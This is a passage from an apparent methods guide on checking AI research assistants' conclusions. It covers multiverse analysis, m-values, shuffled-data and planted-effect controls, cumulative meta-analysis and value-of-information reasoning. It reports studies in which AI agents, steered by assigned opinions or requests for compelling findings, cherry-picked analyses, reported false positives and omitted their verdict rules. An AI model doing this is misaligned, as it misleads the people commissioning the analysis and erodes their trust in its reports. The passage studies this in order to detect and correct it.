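- The abstract gives median response times of 19.0 and 10.8 months, but these cover only the 17.5% of women whose tumours responded, about 35 in each group. The women who respond to one drug may differ from those who respond to the other, so this is no longer a comparison of randomly formed groups. The ratio of 1.35 avoids the problem by counting everyone, and an assistant should keep it in the report.
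- The original abstract left out the time to treatment failure, which differed little between the drugs, and the deaths, which were slightly more common with fulvestrant.

The version without spin is also flawed, because it concludes that fulvestrant "was not more effective" even though the interval includes a 26% lower rate of progression. An assistant that adopted this conclusion instead of the authors' would replace an unsupported claim of equivalence with an apparent finding of no benefit.

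The authors may nevertheless be right about the drug. Robertson and colleagues also concluded that fulvestrant was at least as effective, using data from twice as many women. Their abstract gives neither a hazard ratio for progression nor the limit they used to define "no worse", so the assistant's next step is to get the full article and compare its confidence interval with the commissioner's own limit.

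## Checking that a conclusion drawn from data would hold up

An AI research assistant that analyses data has to choose which people to include, what to measure, what to adjust for and which statistical model to fit. Its report usually presents one set of choices. A reader who reruns the code and gets the same number has reproduced the calculation, but other defensible choices might have led to a different conclusion.

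Suppose the health service has patient records instead of trials. The assistant could count everyone with a prescription for the tablet or only those who renewed it. It could count all stones that show up on a scan or only those that cause pain, and it could adjust for diet or not. Those three choices allow eight analyses, and ten such choices allow 1,024. A reader who sees only one analysis can't tell what results the others would have given.

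### Same data, different answers

Human researchers, too, can reach different conclusions from the same data. In 2018, Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees show more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. Breznau and colleagues later had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes, and the estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

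Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated the exercise with four models from 2025, three datasets and almost 5,000 runs. An AI auditor passed 67% of the runs. On one question, about television news and political views, even the runs that passed produced conflicting results about the direction of the effect. Some instructions described the hypothesis as implausible, while others openly encouraged the agent to try analyses until one supported it. The share of "supported" verdicts differed between those extremes by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

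A stated opinion can be enough, as Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* with agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers told some agents they were scientists who wanted much tougher immigration laws, and others that they were scientists who wanted much looser ones. All the agents received the same survey data, question about support for welfare and instruction to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and chose one to report. The researchers ran 20 agents for each opinion and repeated the experiment with questions about coffee, social media and gut bacteria, producing 160 reports in total.

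The anti-immigration agents tended to report that immigration reduces support for welfare, and the pro-immigration agents that it increases support. The gap between their average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. Shuffling the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link to welfare support, shrank the gap but did not eliminate it.

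An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%). Human experts checked 40 of them, and a majority passed 31 (78%). The reviewers saw a summary of the reported analysis but not the 99 other analyses the agent had left out, so they could judge only whether the reported one was defensible.

The agents with opposing views started with nearly identical results, which diverged over the ten rounds. Models that used the total number of immigrants in a country were much more likely to give a negative estimate, and models that used the flow of migrants were more likely to give a positive one. Each group of agents favoured the measure that suited its opinion, then also tended to pick a result that supported that opinion from the 100 it had.

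Newer models seem to resist this kind of steering. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich reran the immigration experiment in *Inference After Coding Agents* (2026). With Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents reported a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported a significant positive one. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned opinion.

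A direct request for supportive findings is harder for AI agents to resist than an assigned opinion. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) found that assigning an opinion did not shift the verdicts of Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. But when the agents were told to select results that supported the hypothesis, the share of Claude's runs that called it supported rose from 10% to 90%. Claude's estimates barely changed, but it mostly left out of its reports the rule for turning estimates into a verdict. Whoever commissions the analysis can prevent this by setting the rule in advance and checking that the report applies it.

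### How unusual the reported result is

A *p*-value takes the analysis as fixed and asks about chance in the data. Miao and colleagues propose a companion, the m-value (for "multiverse"), which keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis. If *t* is the reported result and *T* is the result of another acceptable analysis drawn at random, then

*m* = 2 × min{Pr(*T* ≤ *t*), Pr(*T* ≥ *t*)}.

A result in the middle of the range has an m-value near 1. An m-value of 0.05 means that 2.5% of the analyses gave a result at least as far out on the same side.

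To estimate it, the researchers ran agents with opposing and neutral views, recorded every model the agents fitted and discarded those that failed the AI review. For the immigration question, 4,392 models remained. The middle 95% of their *z*-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error) ran from −5.3 to 2.9. A value beyond about ±2 is statistically significant, so analyses of the same data that passed the review found significant effects in both directions. The range of effect sizes was about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis.

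A statistically significant result can still be typical of what agents find. Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6 Luna the same survey and a request from an imaginary pro-immigration think tank to lead with the most compelling finding. The agent reported that people in countries with more immigrants were less likely to say the government should support the unemployed (*z* = −2.63, *p* = 0.012). Of 811 analyses by agents with various instructions, about 12% gave a *z*-statistic that low or lower, so the m-value was 0.23.

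The m-value depends on which analyses are in the comparison, so adding agents with extreme views can make an extreme result look ordinary. Listing choices in advance doesn't fully solve this, because agents make choices that nobody listed. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of the 1,120 items recovered from Bertran and colleagues' runs fell outside the prepared categories. An unusual analysis may also be the only one that adjusts for the right thing, so a small m-value doesn't make the result false, but it is a good reason to ask why the assistant chose that analysis.

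### Shuffled data and harmless changes

The m-value does not reveal whether an assistant would have reached the same conclusion from data with nothing in them. A negative control does, because it repeats the work on data in which the right answer is known to be "no effect". Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, combined a negative control with small changes that should not affect a competent analyst:

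1. Ask a yes-or-no question about a dataset and have the assistant answer from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).
2. Make five versions of the task. One adds irrelevant columns, one replaces the column names with generic labels and one swaps the names around. The other two begin the question with a strong opinion that the answer is yes, or that it is no.
3. Run each version 20 times, which gives 100 scores.
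4. Shuffle the values within every column separately, so that no column is related to any other, and collect another 100 scores in the same way.
5. Apply the "Yes" check, which tests whether the average score on the real data is reliably above 50. The researchers redrew the 100 scores at random 10,000 times and counted how often the average was 50 or lower.
6. Apply the overlap check, which compares the scores from the real and shuffled data.

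The overlap coefficient is the area that the two distributions of scores share:

OVL = ∫ min{*f*(real), *f*(shuffled)}.

The overlap between the real-data scores and the shuffled-data scores is 0 if the two sets never coincide and 1 if they are identical. Suppose 5% of real-data scores are below 25, 25% are between 25 and 50, and 70% are above 50, while the shares for shuffled data are 70%, 25% and 5%. Adding the smaller share in each band gives a rough overlap of 5% + 25% + 5%, or 0.35. The researchers required an overlap below 0.2.

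Swapping the column names is arguably not harmless, since an analyst who trusts the labels could use the wrong column. But the choice among the five versions explained only about 2.5% of the variation in scores.

The table gives the results for GPT-5.2-Codex, an older model, on eleven published datasets.

| Question | Average score, real data | Average score, shuffled data | Overlap | Checks passed |
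|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an instructor's beauty affect student ratings? | 70 | 7 | 0.00 | both |
| Do modern humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 94 | 27 | 0.02 | both |
| Do referees give dark-skinned footballers more red cards? | 64 | 23 | 0.05 | both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 70 | 30 | 0.07 | both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 53 | 30 | 0.10 | both |
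| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 56 | 17 | 0.28 | "Yes" only |
| Do group size and location affect which capuchin monkeys win a contest? | 30 | 25 | 0.54 | neither |
| Do people take fewer precautions against hurricanes with feminine names? | 28 | 21 | 0.55 | neither |
| Does a simplified page layout help people with dyslexia read faster? | 21 | 25 | 0.68 | neither |
| Do people with children have fewer affairs? | 21 | 30 | 0.75 | neither |
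| Does children's copying of others vary with culture and age? | 34 | 32 | 0.84 | neither |

A single run could have produced a yes on any of the eleven datasets, including the six that failed at least one check. Human analysts' conclusions also vary. Rewolinski and colleagues had three data scientists score the reports of Silberzahn's 29 teams. Of those reports, 76% leaned towards yes, compared with 86% of the agent's runs.

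Whether a conclusion passes the check depends on what counts as "nothing to find" in the comparison data. The football and mortgage conclusions no longer passed when the comparison data contained a weak signal that explained 1% of the variation. This version of the check is suitable when the person who commissioned the analysis has set the smallest effect that matters.

### The school case

The question about schools was whether a lower student–teacher ratio is associated with higher academic performance. Over 100 runs, the average score was 55.8 with a standard deviation of 19.9. The standard error of the average is 19.9 / √100, or about 2.0, so the average is 2.9 standard errors above 50. The "Yes" check gave *p* = 0.002.

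That *p*-value describes the assistant and gives little information about schools. With 10,000 runs on the same data, an average of 50.5 would also pass the "Yes" check. The mortgage question had a similar average (53.5), so the "Yes" check alone could not distinguish the two cases.

The overlap check did distinguish them. The overlap was 0.28 for schools, above the limit of 0.2, and 0.10 for mortgages. Rewolinski and colleagues interpret overlap above the limit as a warning that the positive conclusion may not come from the data. That seems too harsh for schools. The scores on shuffled data averaged only 17, with a standard deviation of 11, so most of the overlap must come from runs that looked at the real data and answered "no". The assistant scored the real data 39 points higher on average than the shuffled data, so it was responding to something in the real data, but its runs disagreed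 about what the data showed. The limit of 0.2 is also a convention, and the schools case would have passed at 0.3.

The useful next step is to sort the runs by their answers and look for the choice that divides them. The runs might differ in whether they adjusted for family income, which matters because richer districts can afford more teachers. In that case, some runs would be testing whether small classes improve results, which requires the adjustment, and others only whether small classes and good results go together, which does not. Running the original question another hundred times would not help, so the commissioner would need to make the claim more precise.

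### Findings in data that contain none

In some runs, the agent gave a confident yes even on shuffled data. In one, it compared affairs among people with and without children and got *p*-values of 0.78 and 0.87, both far from significant, but still concluded that having children is associated with fewer affairs and gave a score of 80. In other runs, the agent tried several tests and based its answer on one with a low *p*-value.

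Current models do this too when the request encourages it. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of a job-support programme that had no effect on any outcome, then asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding", letting them choose the outcome, the follow-up time and the people to include. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a statistically significant result in 54% of the datasets, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1 Sol in 88% and GPT-6 Luna in 98%. A single test fixed in advance would give a significant result in about 5%. A neutral question would probably produce fewer false findings, but many people ask for something interesting.

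Because an agent can start again with no memory of its first attempt, the researchers could measure how much its choice of analysis depended on the result. They gave it random parts of the data and counted how often it chose its original analysis again. If *a*₁ is that rate when the analysis gives a *p*-value at least as low as the original *p*, and *a*₀ is the rate when it doesn't, the corrected value is

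*p*′ = *pa*₁ / (*pa*₁ + (1 − *p*)*a*₀).

In the think-tank example, the agent chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable cases and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones. It had favoured this analysis partly because the result looked significant, which the m-value did not show. Correcting for this raises *p* from 0.012 to 0.030, still below the 5% threshold. On the simulated trials with no effect, the correction reduced Luna's false-positive rate from 98% to 5%.

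Agents that run their own experiments can also mistake noise for progress. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) examined logs from agents trying to train a small language model faster or improve chip designs. They compared the agents' conclusion from each experiment with the logged result, and counted an improvement as real if it beat the run's previous best.

| The agent's reading of the result | Real improvements, model training | Real improvements, chip design |
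|---|---|---|
| An improvement | 16% | 29% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% |
| No verdict stated | 3% | 31% |

In the training task, repeating the same set-up changed the result by more than most deliberate changes did. The agents then built on improvements that weren't real in 194 of 324 follow-up experiments (60%). In chip design, the agents' judgments of which improvements were real were almost uninformative, and one in five results they dismissed was a real improvement. An agent can avoid many errors of both kinds by first repeating the unchanged set-up several times to learn how much results vary by chance.

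### Planting a known effect

An assistant that always answers "no effect" passes every negative control. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) notes this limitation of its own test, so it also uses a positive control, data with real effects of known size, to measure how often the assistant detects them. Liu's simulated investment returns included both kinds of control, because some sets had a real signal and others had none.

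For the six kidney stone trials, a commissioner could make one like this:

1. Within each trial, shuffle which people are labelled as taking the tablet, which removes any real effect.
2. Pick one in five of the people in the new "tablet" group who had another stone, at random, and change their record to "no stone". If 300 per 1,000 had a stone, about 240 now do.
3. Update any description of the data that no longer fits. Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents noticed such mismatches and spent time trying to explain them.
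4. Give the data to the assistant with the usual question, and repeat with new random draws.
5. Run a standard statistical test on the same data for comparison.

With 3,400 people in two equal groups, a standard test would detect this effect about 98% of the time. If the commissioner plants a reduction of only 20 per 1,000, the test would detect it about 25% of the time, so an assistant that missed it would usually not be at fault. This comparison shows whether a verdict of "undetermined" reflects the data or weak work.

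| Standard test finds the planted effect | Assistant finds it | What to make of "undetermined" on the real data |
|---|---|---|
| Usually | Usually | The assistant can find effects this large, so the real effect is probably smaller or absent |
| Usually | Rarely | The work is too weak to rely on |
| Rarely | Rarely | The data cannot settle a claim about an effect this small |
| Rarely | Usually | The assistant may report effects too readily, so check its answers on shuffled data |

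A high detection rate means little unless the assistant also avoids reporting findings in data with no effect. Gunsilius and colleagues planted an effect of 6.2 percentage points on employment in their simulated trials. A test fixed in advance would have detected it 79% of the time. Luna reported a significant finding in all 99 datasets, but it did so almost as often when there was no effect. In 12 of the 99 datasets with the planted effect, its finding concerned an outcome that the programme had not affected. After the correction for selective choice, the detection rate was 49.5%, so removing the false positives also removed many real findings.

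Agents' own corrections can eliminate even more real findings. Sol had reported the same real effect in 49 datasets. After its own adjustments for the number of tests, 30 of those findings remained significant, compared with 39 under the researchers' correction. Sol also made an adjustment in some runs but not in others.

For numerical outcomes, Rewolinski and colleagues planted signals by fitting a regression and adding random noise to its predictions. For the signal to explain a share *s* of the variation, the noise must have (1 − *s*)/*s* times the variance of the predictions. At 1%, the noise has 99 times their variance. The agent's scores generally rose as the signal got stronger, except on two questions where the signal supported the answer "no".

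A positive control can also show that a check is too weak for a clean result to be reassuring. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) describes a method for finding the kinds of question on which a language model makes more errors. In simulations of two of its audits, a planted difference in error rates had to be 36 or 37 percentage points for the method to find it about 80% of the time, so large problems may remain even when the method finds nothing.

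### How many runs, and at what cost

Rewolinski and colleagues used 200 runs per dataset, but most questions needed far fewer. When they sampled only five to ten runs each on real and shuffled data, 8 of the 11 datasets got the same classification at least 95% of the time. The football question needed about 15. The school question was classified differently more than half the time until there were about 50 runs, and the mortgage question was not classified consistently until there were about 100. Using only two or three runs can make the "Yes" check misleading, because if all of them happen to score above 50, the calculation gives *p* ≈ 0.0001 whatever the true average is.

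Miao and colleagues paid about $1.68 per run, in which an agent fitted 100 models, and about $100 to map the whole immigration question. At $1.68 per run, ten runs each on real, shuffled and planted data would cost about $50, and a hundred of each about $500. These are rough estimates, since prices differ between models and tasks. It makes sense to start with ten of each and add more if the average is near 50 or the runs disagree. The correction for selective choice needs more runs, since Gunsilius and colleagues used 240 to 3,000 repeat runs per finding.

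Asking the assistant how stable its answer is doesn't work well, though it takes less work than repeating the analysis. Rewolinski and colleagues had a second agent review each analysis and predict how often a repeat would give a higher score. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.34 with the actual outcomes on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data.

### Why a stable answer can still be wrong

These controls don't detect a cause that nobody measured. If coffee drinkers get fewer kidney stones only because they drink more fluid, and a survey didn't ask about fluid, every run on the real data would still link coffee to fewer stones. Shuffling the data would remove the link, so the conclusion that coffee prevents stones would pass both checks. The assistant would probably also find a planted effect.

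Repeated runs also share any quirk of the sample, which is why Zhong and colleagues redrew the participants at random.

Models also share some habits. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) recommends using models from at least two providers, which helps when their habits differ. But when Alizadeh and colleagues' two agents combined several survey questions into one measure of support for welfare, both agents' estimates differed from those of human teams in the same direction.

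Finally, a stable answer may come from the agent's memory. In pilot runs, Bertran and colleagues saw some agents recall the published result of the football study without analysing the data. Giving the columns generic names makes recall harder. Confounding is harder to rule out than recall, because someone has to know how the data came about, including which questions weren't in the survey.

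## Deciding whether more research is needed

A thorough search and a sound analysis can still leave it unclear whether a claim is true. An AI research assistant may then say that more research is needed, as human reviewers usually do. But human reviewers say this almost as often when they have found an answer, so readers learn very little from the statement alone. Recommending more research is useful only when a further study could change what someone does.

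### How often reviews end without a verdict

In 2011, researchers sorted the conclusions of 1,128 randomly sampled Cochrane reviews. The reviewers had judged the treatment likely to be beneficial in about 45% of them, and had concluded that the evidence supported neither benefit nor harm in another 45%. The counts below come from the published percentages.

| Reviewers' conclusion | Asked for more research | Did not ask |
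|---|---|---|
| Treatment likely to be beneficial | 488 | 23 |
| Evidence supports neither benefit nor harm | 499 | 9 |

Only 23 of the 1,128 reviews (2%) found a likely benefit and did not ask for further studies. Reviewers asked for more research in 95% of the reviews that found a likely benefit and in 98% of those that found evidence of neither benefit nor harm. A request for more research therefore gave readers almost no information about what a review had concluded.

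Other samples give quite different figures, largely because researchers have defined "no verdict" in different ways.

| Sample | Reviews | No verdict | What counted as no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane, all topics, 2011 | 1,128 | 45% | Evidence supports neither benefit nor harm |
| Cochrane, all topics, 2010–11 | 852 | 58% | Insufficient evidence on an intervention, even if another one worked |
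| Cochrane, newborn babies, to 2015 | 276 | 63% | "Unclear", but also "perhaps beneficial" and "perhaps non-beneficial" |
| Pain from nerve damage, to 2018 | 160 | 77% | Any uncertain conclusion about benefit or safety |
| Cochrane plain-language summaries, to 2019 | 4,360 | 80% | No clear conclusion, or a conclusion with a request for more research |

The second row comes from *Cochrane systematic reviews as a source of information for practice and trials*. The fourth comes from *Reasons and factors associated with inconclusiveness of systematic reviews about interventions*. Under its very strict rule, a review that compared five drugs and reached firm conclusions about four counted as inconclusive. Of the 173 "inconclusive" reviews about newborn babies, 85 leaned towards an answer.

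The last row comes from Banić, Fidahić and colleagues (2022), *Conclusiveness, linguistic characteristics and readability of Cochrane plain language summaries*. Only 425 of the 4,360 summaries they studied (10%) gave a definite verdict. The 80% figure excludes another 438 (10%), whose reviews had found no eligible studies. The biggest group, 1,301 summaries (30%), gave no opinion about the treatment. Banić and colleagues argue that an inconclusive summary isn't bad if its review was inconclusive, but that a summary with no clear concluding message is badly written.

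*Conclusiveness of Cochrane Reviews on Nursing Interventions for Patients with Cancer* reports that earlier counts classed between 45% and 80% of Cochrane reviews as conclusive. Because definitions of "conclusive" vary this much, there is no single normal rate of undetermined verdicts for an assistant to match.

### Reviews with no studies in them

An "empty review" is one in which the reviewers found no study that met their criteria. *Empty review evaluation* (Jones, 2022) counted 495 among 6,488 new and updated Cochrane reviews from August 2010 to August 2021, or 7.6%, compared with 8.6% up to 2010.

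One empty review, from 2011, asked whether doctors should advise people with chest infections and similar illnesses to drink more fluids. Doctors commonly give that advice, but the reviewers found no eligible trial of it. A hurried reader could conclude that drinking more doesn't help. The University of Birmingham's *How empty are empty reviews?* calls this misreading dangerous, and notes that a review can also be empty because its question was too narrow or its criteria too strict.

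Cochrane staff disagree about whether empty reviews are worth publishing. Supporters say these reviews address an important question and can guide future research. Opponents say they take too much time and money and can mislead readers about the available evidence.

An assistant can produce an empty review, one that finds no eligible studies, in minutes. The wasted effort matters less than it would for a human team, but readers are just as likely to misread the result. The assistant should report which studies it was looking for, where it looked and which criterion excluded the studies that came closest to qualifying. If the question was about teenagers and the only trials of a treatment enrolled adults, those trials are still indirect evidence, and whoever commissioned the review may prefer a low-certainty answer to none.

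### Thin evidence or habit

Reviewers may reach no conclusion because the evidence is too weak to support one. Of 100 Cochrane reviews with uncertain findings about pregnancy and newborn babies, 81 lacked trials or had trials that were too small. Seventeen of the 81 had no trials, 13 had one, and 51 had several that together included too few people. Other common problems were trials that didn't match the review's question or measured the wrong outcomes.

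The reviews of nerve pain fit this explanation too. The inconclusive reviews covered a median of 728 patients, compared with 1,596 for the conclusive ones. Reviewers blamed the lack of a conclusion on having too few participants in 51% of the inconclusive reviews and too few trials in 41%.

But some findings look more like habit. Reviewers who found a likely benefit still asked for more research 95% of the time, which thin evidence can't explain. They may have had good questions left about doses, side effects or particular patients, but it is hard to believe that nearly all of them had a question worth a new trial. Thin evidence can't explain the summaries with no opinion either, because the reviewers could have written that the evidence was thin.

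The reviews about newborn babies are harder to interpret. The share that were conclusive fell from 70% before 2000 to 35% afterwards. The researchers could not clearly attribute the fall to the amount of evidence, and the total number of babies studied was not independently linked to whether a review was conclusive. Reviewers may have become more cautious, but newer treatments are also compared with better old ones, so the differences between them may be smaller and harder to establish.

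Among reviews of nerve pain, those with better methods were less likely to reach a conclusion. On an 11-point checklist of review quality, the inconclusive reviews had a median score of 8 and the conclusive ones 6. Only 4 of 44 Cochrane reviews were conclusive, compared with 33 of 116 others. Inconclusive reviews were also more likely to grade the quality of the evidence (42% did, compared with 22% of conclusive ones), though the paper's abstract mistakenly reverses this comparison. Careful reviewers may notice flaws that others miss, or they may belong to a profession that rewards caution, and these data fit both explanations.

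Most undetermined verdicts probably result from thin evidence, but many requests for more research are probably made out of habit, whatever the verdict. An assistant should therefore decide whether to request more research separately from whether the evidence supports the claim. Another study isn't always worthwhile when a claim is undetermined, and it can be worthwhile when a supported claim leaves a question open.

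### Pooling the results again as each study appears

Reviewers can find out when a question was settled by going back through the studies in order. They pool the first two results, then the first three, and so on, as if they had updated the review each time a study appeared. This is cumulative meta-analysis. After *k* studies, the pooled estimate is

*ȳ*ₖ = (*w*₁*y*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*y*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₖ),

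where *yᵢ* is the result of study *i* and *wᵢ* is its weight, which is larger for more precise studies.

Suppose the six kidney stone trials had appeared in the order below. The figures are the number of people per 1,000 who had a new stone. Each trial's weight is the number of people in it, which is close enough when the trials have similar rates of stones.

| Trial | People so far | This trial alone | All trials so far | 95% confidence interval |
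|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 120 fewer | 120 fewer | 243 fewer to 3 more |
| 2 | 500 | 20 fewer | 60 fewer | 138 fewer to 18 more |
| 3 | 1,000 | 90 fewer | 75 fewer | 130 to 20 fewer |
| 4 | 1,600 | 50 fewer | 66 fewer | 109 to 22 fewer |
| 5 | 2,400 | 70 fewer | 67 fewer | 103 to 32 fewer |
| 6 | 3,400 | 43 fewer | 60 fewer | 90 to 30 fewer |

After the third trial, the whole interval favours the tablet. After the fourth, it also lies entirely beyond the health service's threshold of 20 per 1,000. The last two trials enrolled 1,800 people without changing either conclusion. About 900 of them took a dummy pill, and roughly 54 of those had a stone that the tablet would have prevented.

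*Accumulating Research* (Clarke, Brice and Chalmers, 2014) collected 50 reports containing more than 1,500 real analyses of this kind. One of the best-known analyses covers streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, as a treatment for heart attacks. By 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients had shown that it cut the odds of death by about a quarter (odds ratio 0.74, confidence interval 0.59 to 0.92). Researchers ran another 25 trials with 34,542 patients up to 1988, which narrowed the interval but barely changed the estimate.

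Such waste continues. *Assessment of redundant randomized clinical trials among patients*, a 2023 analysis of heart attack research, identified 775 redundant trials in mainland China. It estimates that 1,091 patients died who would have lived if the trials had not taken place.

Conversely, a question can stay open because every new study is too small to answer it. Over 23 years, researchers ran 16 trials of steroids for brain injury without establishing whether the drugs increased or reduced deaths. One very large trial then showed that they increased deaths. Each of the 16 reports could have truthfully ended with "more research is needed", but another trial of the same size would have been useless.

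Clarke and colleagues chose examples to illustrate what can go wrong and did not estimate how common it is. Their review also has the benefit of hindsight. In 65 meta-analyses that they cite, the estimate came within 10% of its final value after a median of four studies, but nobody could tell beforehand which estimates would change little as more studies were added.

### Aprotinin: one question settled, another open

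The drug aprotinin reduces bleeding during heart surgery. Clarke and colleagues summarise a 2005 cumulative meta-analysis by Fergusson and colleagues of trials that compared aprotinin with a placebo or no treatment. The first trial, in 1987, had 22 patients and gave an odds ratio for needing a blood transfusion of 0.03 (confidence interval 0.00 to 0.56). By June 1992, twelve trials with about 2,500 patients gave a combined odds ratio of 0.25, with a *p*-value below one in a million.

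Researchers kept running trials of aprotinin for another ten years. By June 2002, more than 60 trials had included over 8,000 patients, and the odds ratio for needing a transfusion was 0.34, compared with the earlier estimate of 0.25. If half of untreated patients need a transfusion, an odds ratio of 0.25 means that 20% of patients given aprotinin do, and 0.34 means that 25% do. The later trials corrected an overestimate of the drug's effect, but there had been no real doubt since 1992 that it reduced transfusions.

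Surgeons also needed to know whether aprotinin was safe, especially compared with tranexamic acid and aminocaproic acid, two other drugs that reduce bleeding. They could not learn this from placebo-controlled trials, however many were run. Several meta-analyses of those trials even suggested that aprotinin might reduce deaths. But in 2006, large observational studies linked aprotinin to more deaths and more heart, brain and kidney complications than the other two drugs.

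In *A comparison of aprotinin and lysine analogues in high-risk cardiac surgery*, Fergusson, Hébert and Mazer (2008) compared aprotinin directly with two lysine analogues in a trial of 2,331 high-risk patients. Massive bleeding was somewhat less common with aprotinin (9.5% against 12.1%), but 6.0% of patients given aprotinin died within 30 days, against 3.9% and 4.0% with the other drugs. The risk of death was 1.53 times as high with aprotinin as with the other two drugs (confidence interval 1.06 to 2.22). The investigators stopped the trial early, and the manufacturer, Bayer, suspended marketing of aprotinin in November 2007, according to the US Food and Drug Administration.

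In 2012, the European Medicines Agency called the trial's results unreliable because the groups had received different amounts of the blood thinner heparin and the initial analysis had left out some patients. It recommended allowing aprotinin again, but only for patients at high risk of major blood loss who were having a heart bypass and no other procedure. The investigators replied that restoring about three-quarters of the missing patients gave a similar risk of death, 1.43 times as high (1.00 to 2.06). In 2014, they suggested that regulators require a second large trial comparing aprotinin with one of the other drugs.

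An assistant asked about aprotinin in 2000 could have truthfully written, "Aprotinin reduces bleeding, but more research is needed." The next team planning a placebo trial could have quoted that in support. It would have been more useful to recommend a trial that compared aprotinin with the other drugs and was large enough to compare deaths. Such a trial would need about 1,900 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in deaths from 4% to 6%, whereas the placebo trials had about 130 patients each.

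### Sleeping position: an early warning that nobody followed up

From 1943 to 1988, some books on infant care advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. The American paediatrician Benjamin Spock recommended back sleeping in the 1955 edition of his guide but front sleeping in the 1956 edition, and later argued that babies on their backs were more likely to choke on vomit. The advice for front sleeping rested on theory. In *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (2005), Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues pooled 40 studies in order of publication to find out when the evidence began to contradict that advice.

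The first two studies of babies' sleeping position, from 1965 and 1970, compared babies who had died suddenly with living babies. Together they gave an odds ratio of 2.93 for sudden death among babies who slept on their fronts compared with those who slept on their backs (confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47). Researchers published nothing more on sleeping position until 1986. After campaigns in the early 1990s to stop parents putting babies to sleep on their fronts, sudden infant deaths fell by 50% to 70% in many countries.

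Gilbert and colleagues estimate that the old advice led to 11,000 deaths in England and Wales between 1974 and 1991, and at least 50,000 in the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia. They call the first figure crude. To reach it, they assumed that the death rate would have been as low throughout those years as it was just after the British campaign, and therefore that doctors could have reached the right answer by 1974 and parents would have followed their advice.

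Could a reviewer in 1970 have reached that answer? The evidence was weaker than the headline result suggests:

- In the second study, only about 10 of the babies who died and 6 of the living ones usually slept on their fronts.
- In the first study, coroners recorded the position in which they found the dead babies, while health visitors recorded the usual position of the living ones. A baby can change position during the night.
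- The author of the second study doubted his own result, because it was significant only for babies' usual position and not for the position in which they were found.
- The first study's separate figures for front and back did not appear until 1972, and then only as a chart. Gilbert and colleagues got the exact numbers from the author.
- The comparison of front sleeping with all other positions did not become significant until 1986, with five studies.

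The early evidence may, however, have been stronger than Gilbert and colleagues estimated. The percentages they give for the two early studies imply an odds ratio of about 5 in each, which is hard to reconcile with their pooled figure of 2.93.

A careful reviewer in 1972 would probably have called the claim undetermined under a strict standard of proof. But the reviewer could still have written that front sleeping might be killing babies, that nobody had shown a benefit large enough to justify the risk, and that parents should avoid it in the meantime. The reviewer could also have asked for a specific study that recorded the position in which parents had put each baby down and compared babies of the same age.

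Part of that work was already under way. Several groups collected data on sleeping position during the 1970s and early 1980s but published nothing until 1986 or later. Gilbert and colleagues argue that even if the early results were too weak to change practice, they should have prompted researchers to publish further studies sooner. They estimate that about 600 babies a year were dying in England and Wales because of the advice, so an answer even five years earlier could have saved around 3,000.

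### What a study is worth

A study is worth paying for when it might change a decision and the change would matter enough. Value-of-information analysis quantifies this by comparing the best decision now with the best decision after the study.

Suppose adopting a treatment gains 100 if it works and loses 50 if it doesn't, counted over everyone it would affect. Rejecting it scores 0. If the probability that it works is 90%, adopting it now has an expected value of

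0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85.

With perfect information, the health service would adopt the treatment only if it worked, for an expected value of 0.9 × 100 = 90. Perfect information is therefore worth 90 − 85 = 5, so a study that costs 8 isn't worth running, however good it is.

If the probability is 40%, adopting the treatment now has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50 = 10. Perfect information would raise that to 40, a gain of 30, so a study costing 8 may be worthwhile. Adopting is still the better choice in the meantime, because 40% is above the one-in-three threshold at which the expected gain equals the expected loss.

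The study only "may" be worthwhile because 30 is the most it could be worth, and real studies miss some effects and report others that don't exist. The table shows the value of some imperfect studies before subtracting their cost, assuming each has a 5% false-positive rate.

| Study | Worth if the treatment is 90% likely to work | Worth if it is 40% likely to work |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | 5 | 30 |
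| Detects a real effect 80% of the time | 0 | 20.5 |
| Detects it 50% of the time | 0 | 8.5 |
| Detects it 25% of the time | 0 | 0 |

The zeros are exact. If the treatment is 90% likely to work and a good study finds no effect, the probability falls to 65%, and adopting the treatment is still the better choice. The health service would adopt it whatever the study found, so even a free study would be worth nothing. The same is true of the weakest study when the treatment is 40% likely to work, because a negative result lowers the probability only to 34%, just above the threshold for adoption. The small steroid trials may have been worth little for this reason.

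Delay lowers the value further. If a fifth of the patients need treatment before the results arrive, the study can help only the other four-fifths, and its value falls from 20.5 to 16.4. The results may also apply poorly to the patients in question, and doctors may ignore the findings. But a study can also inform decisions elsewhere, which this calculation leaves out.

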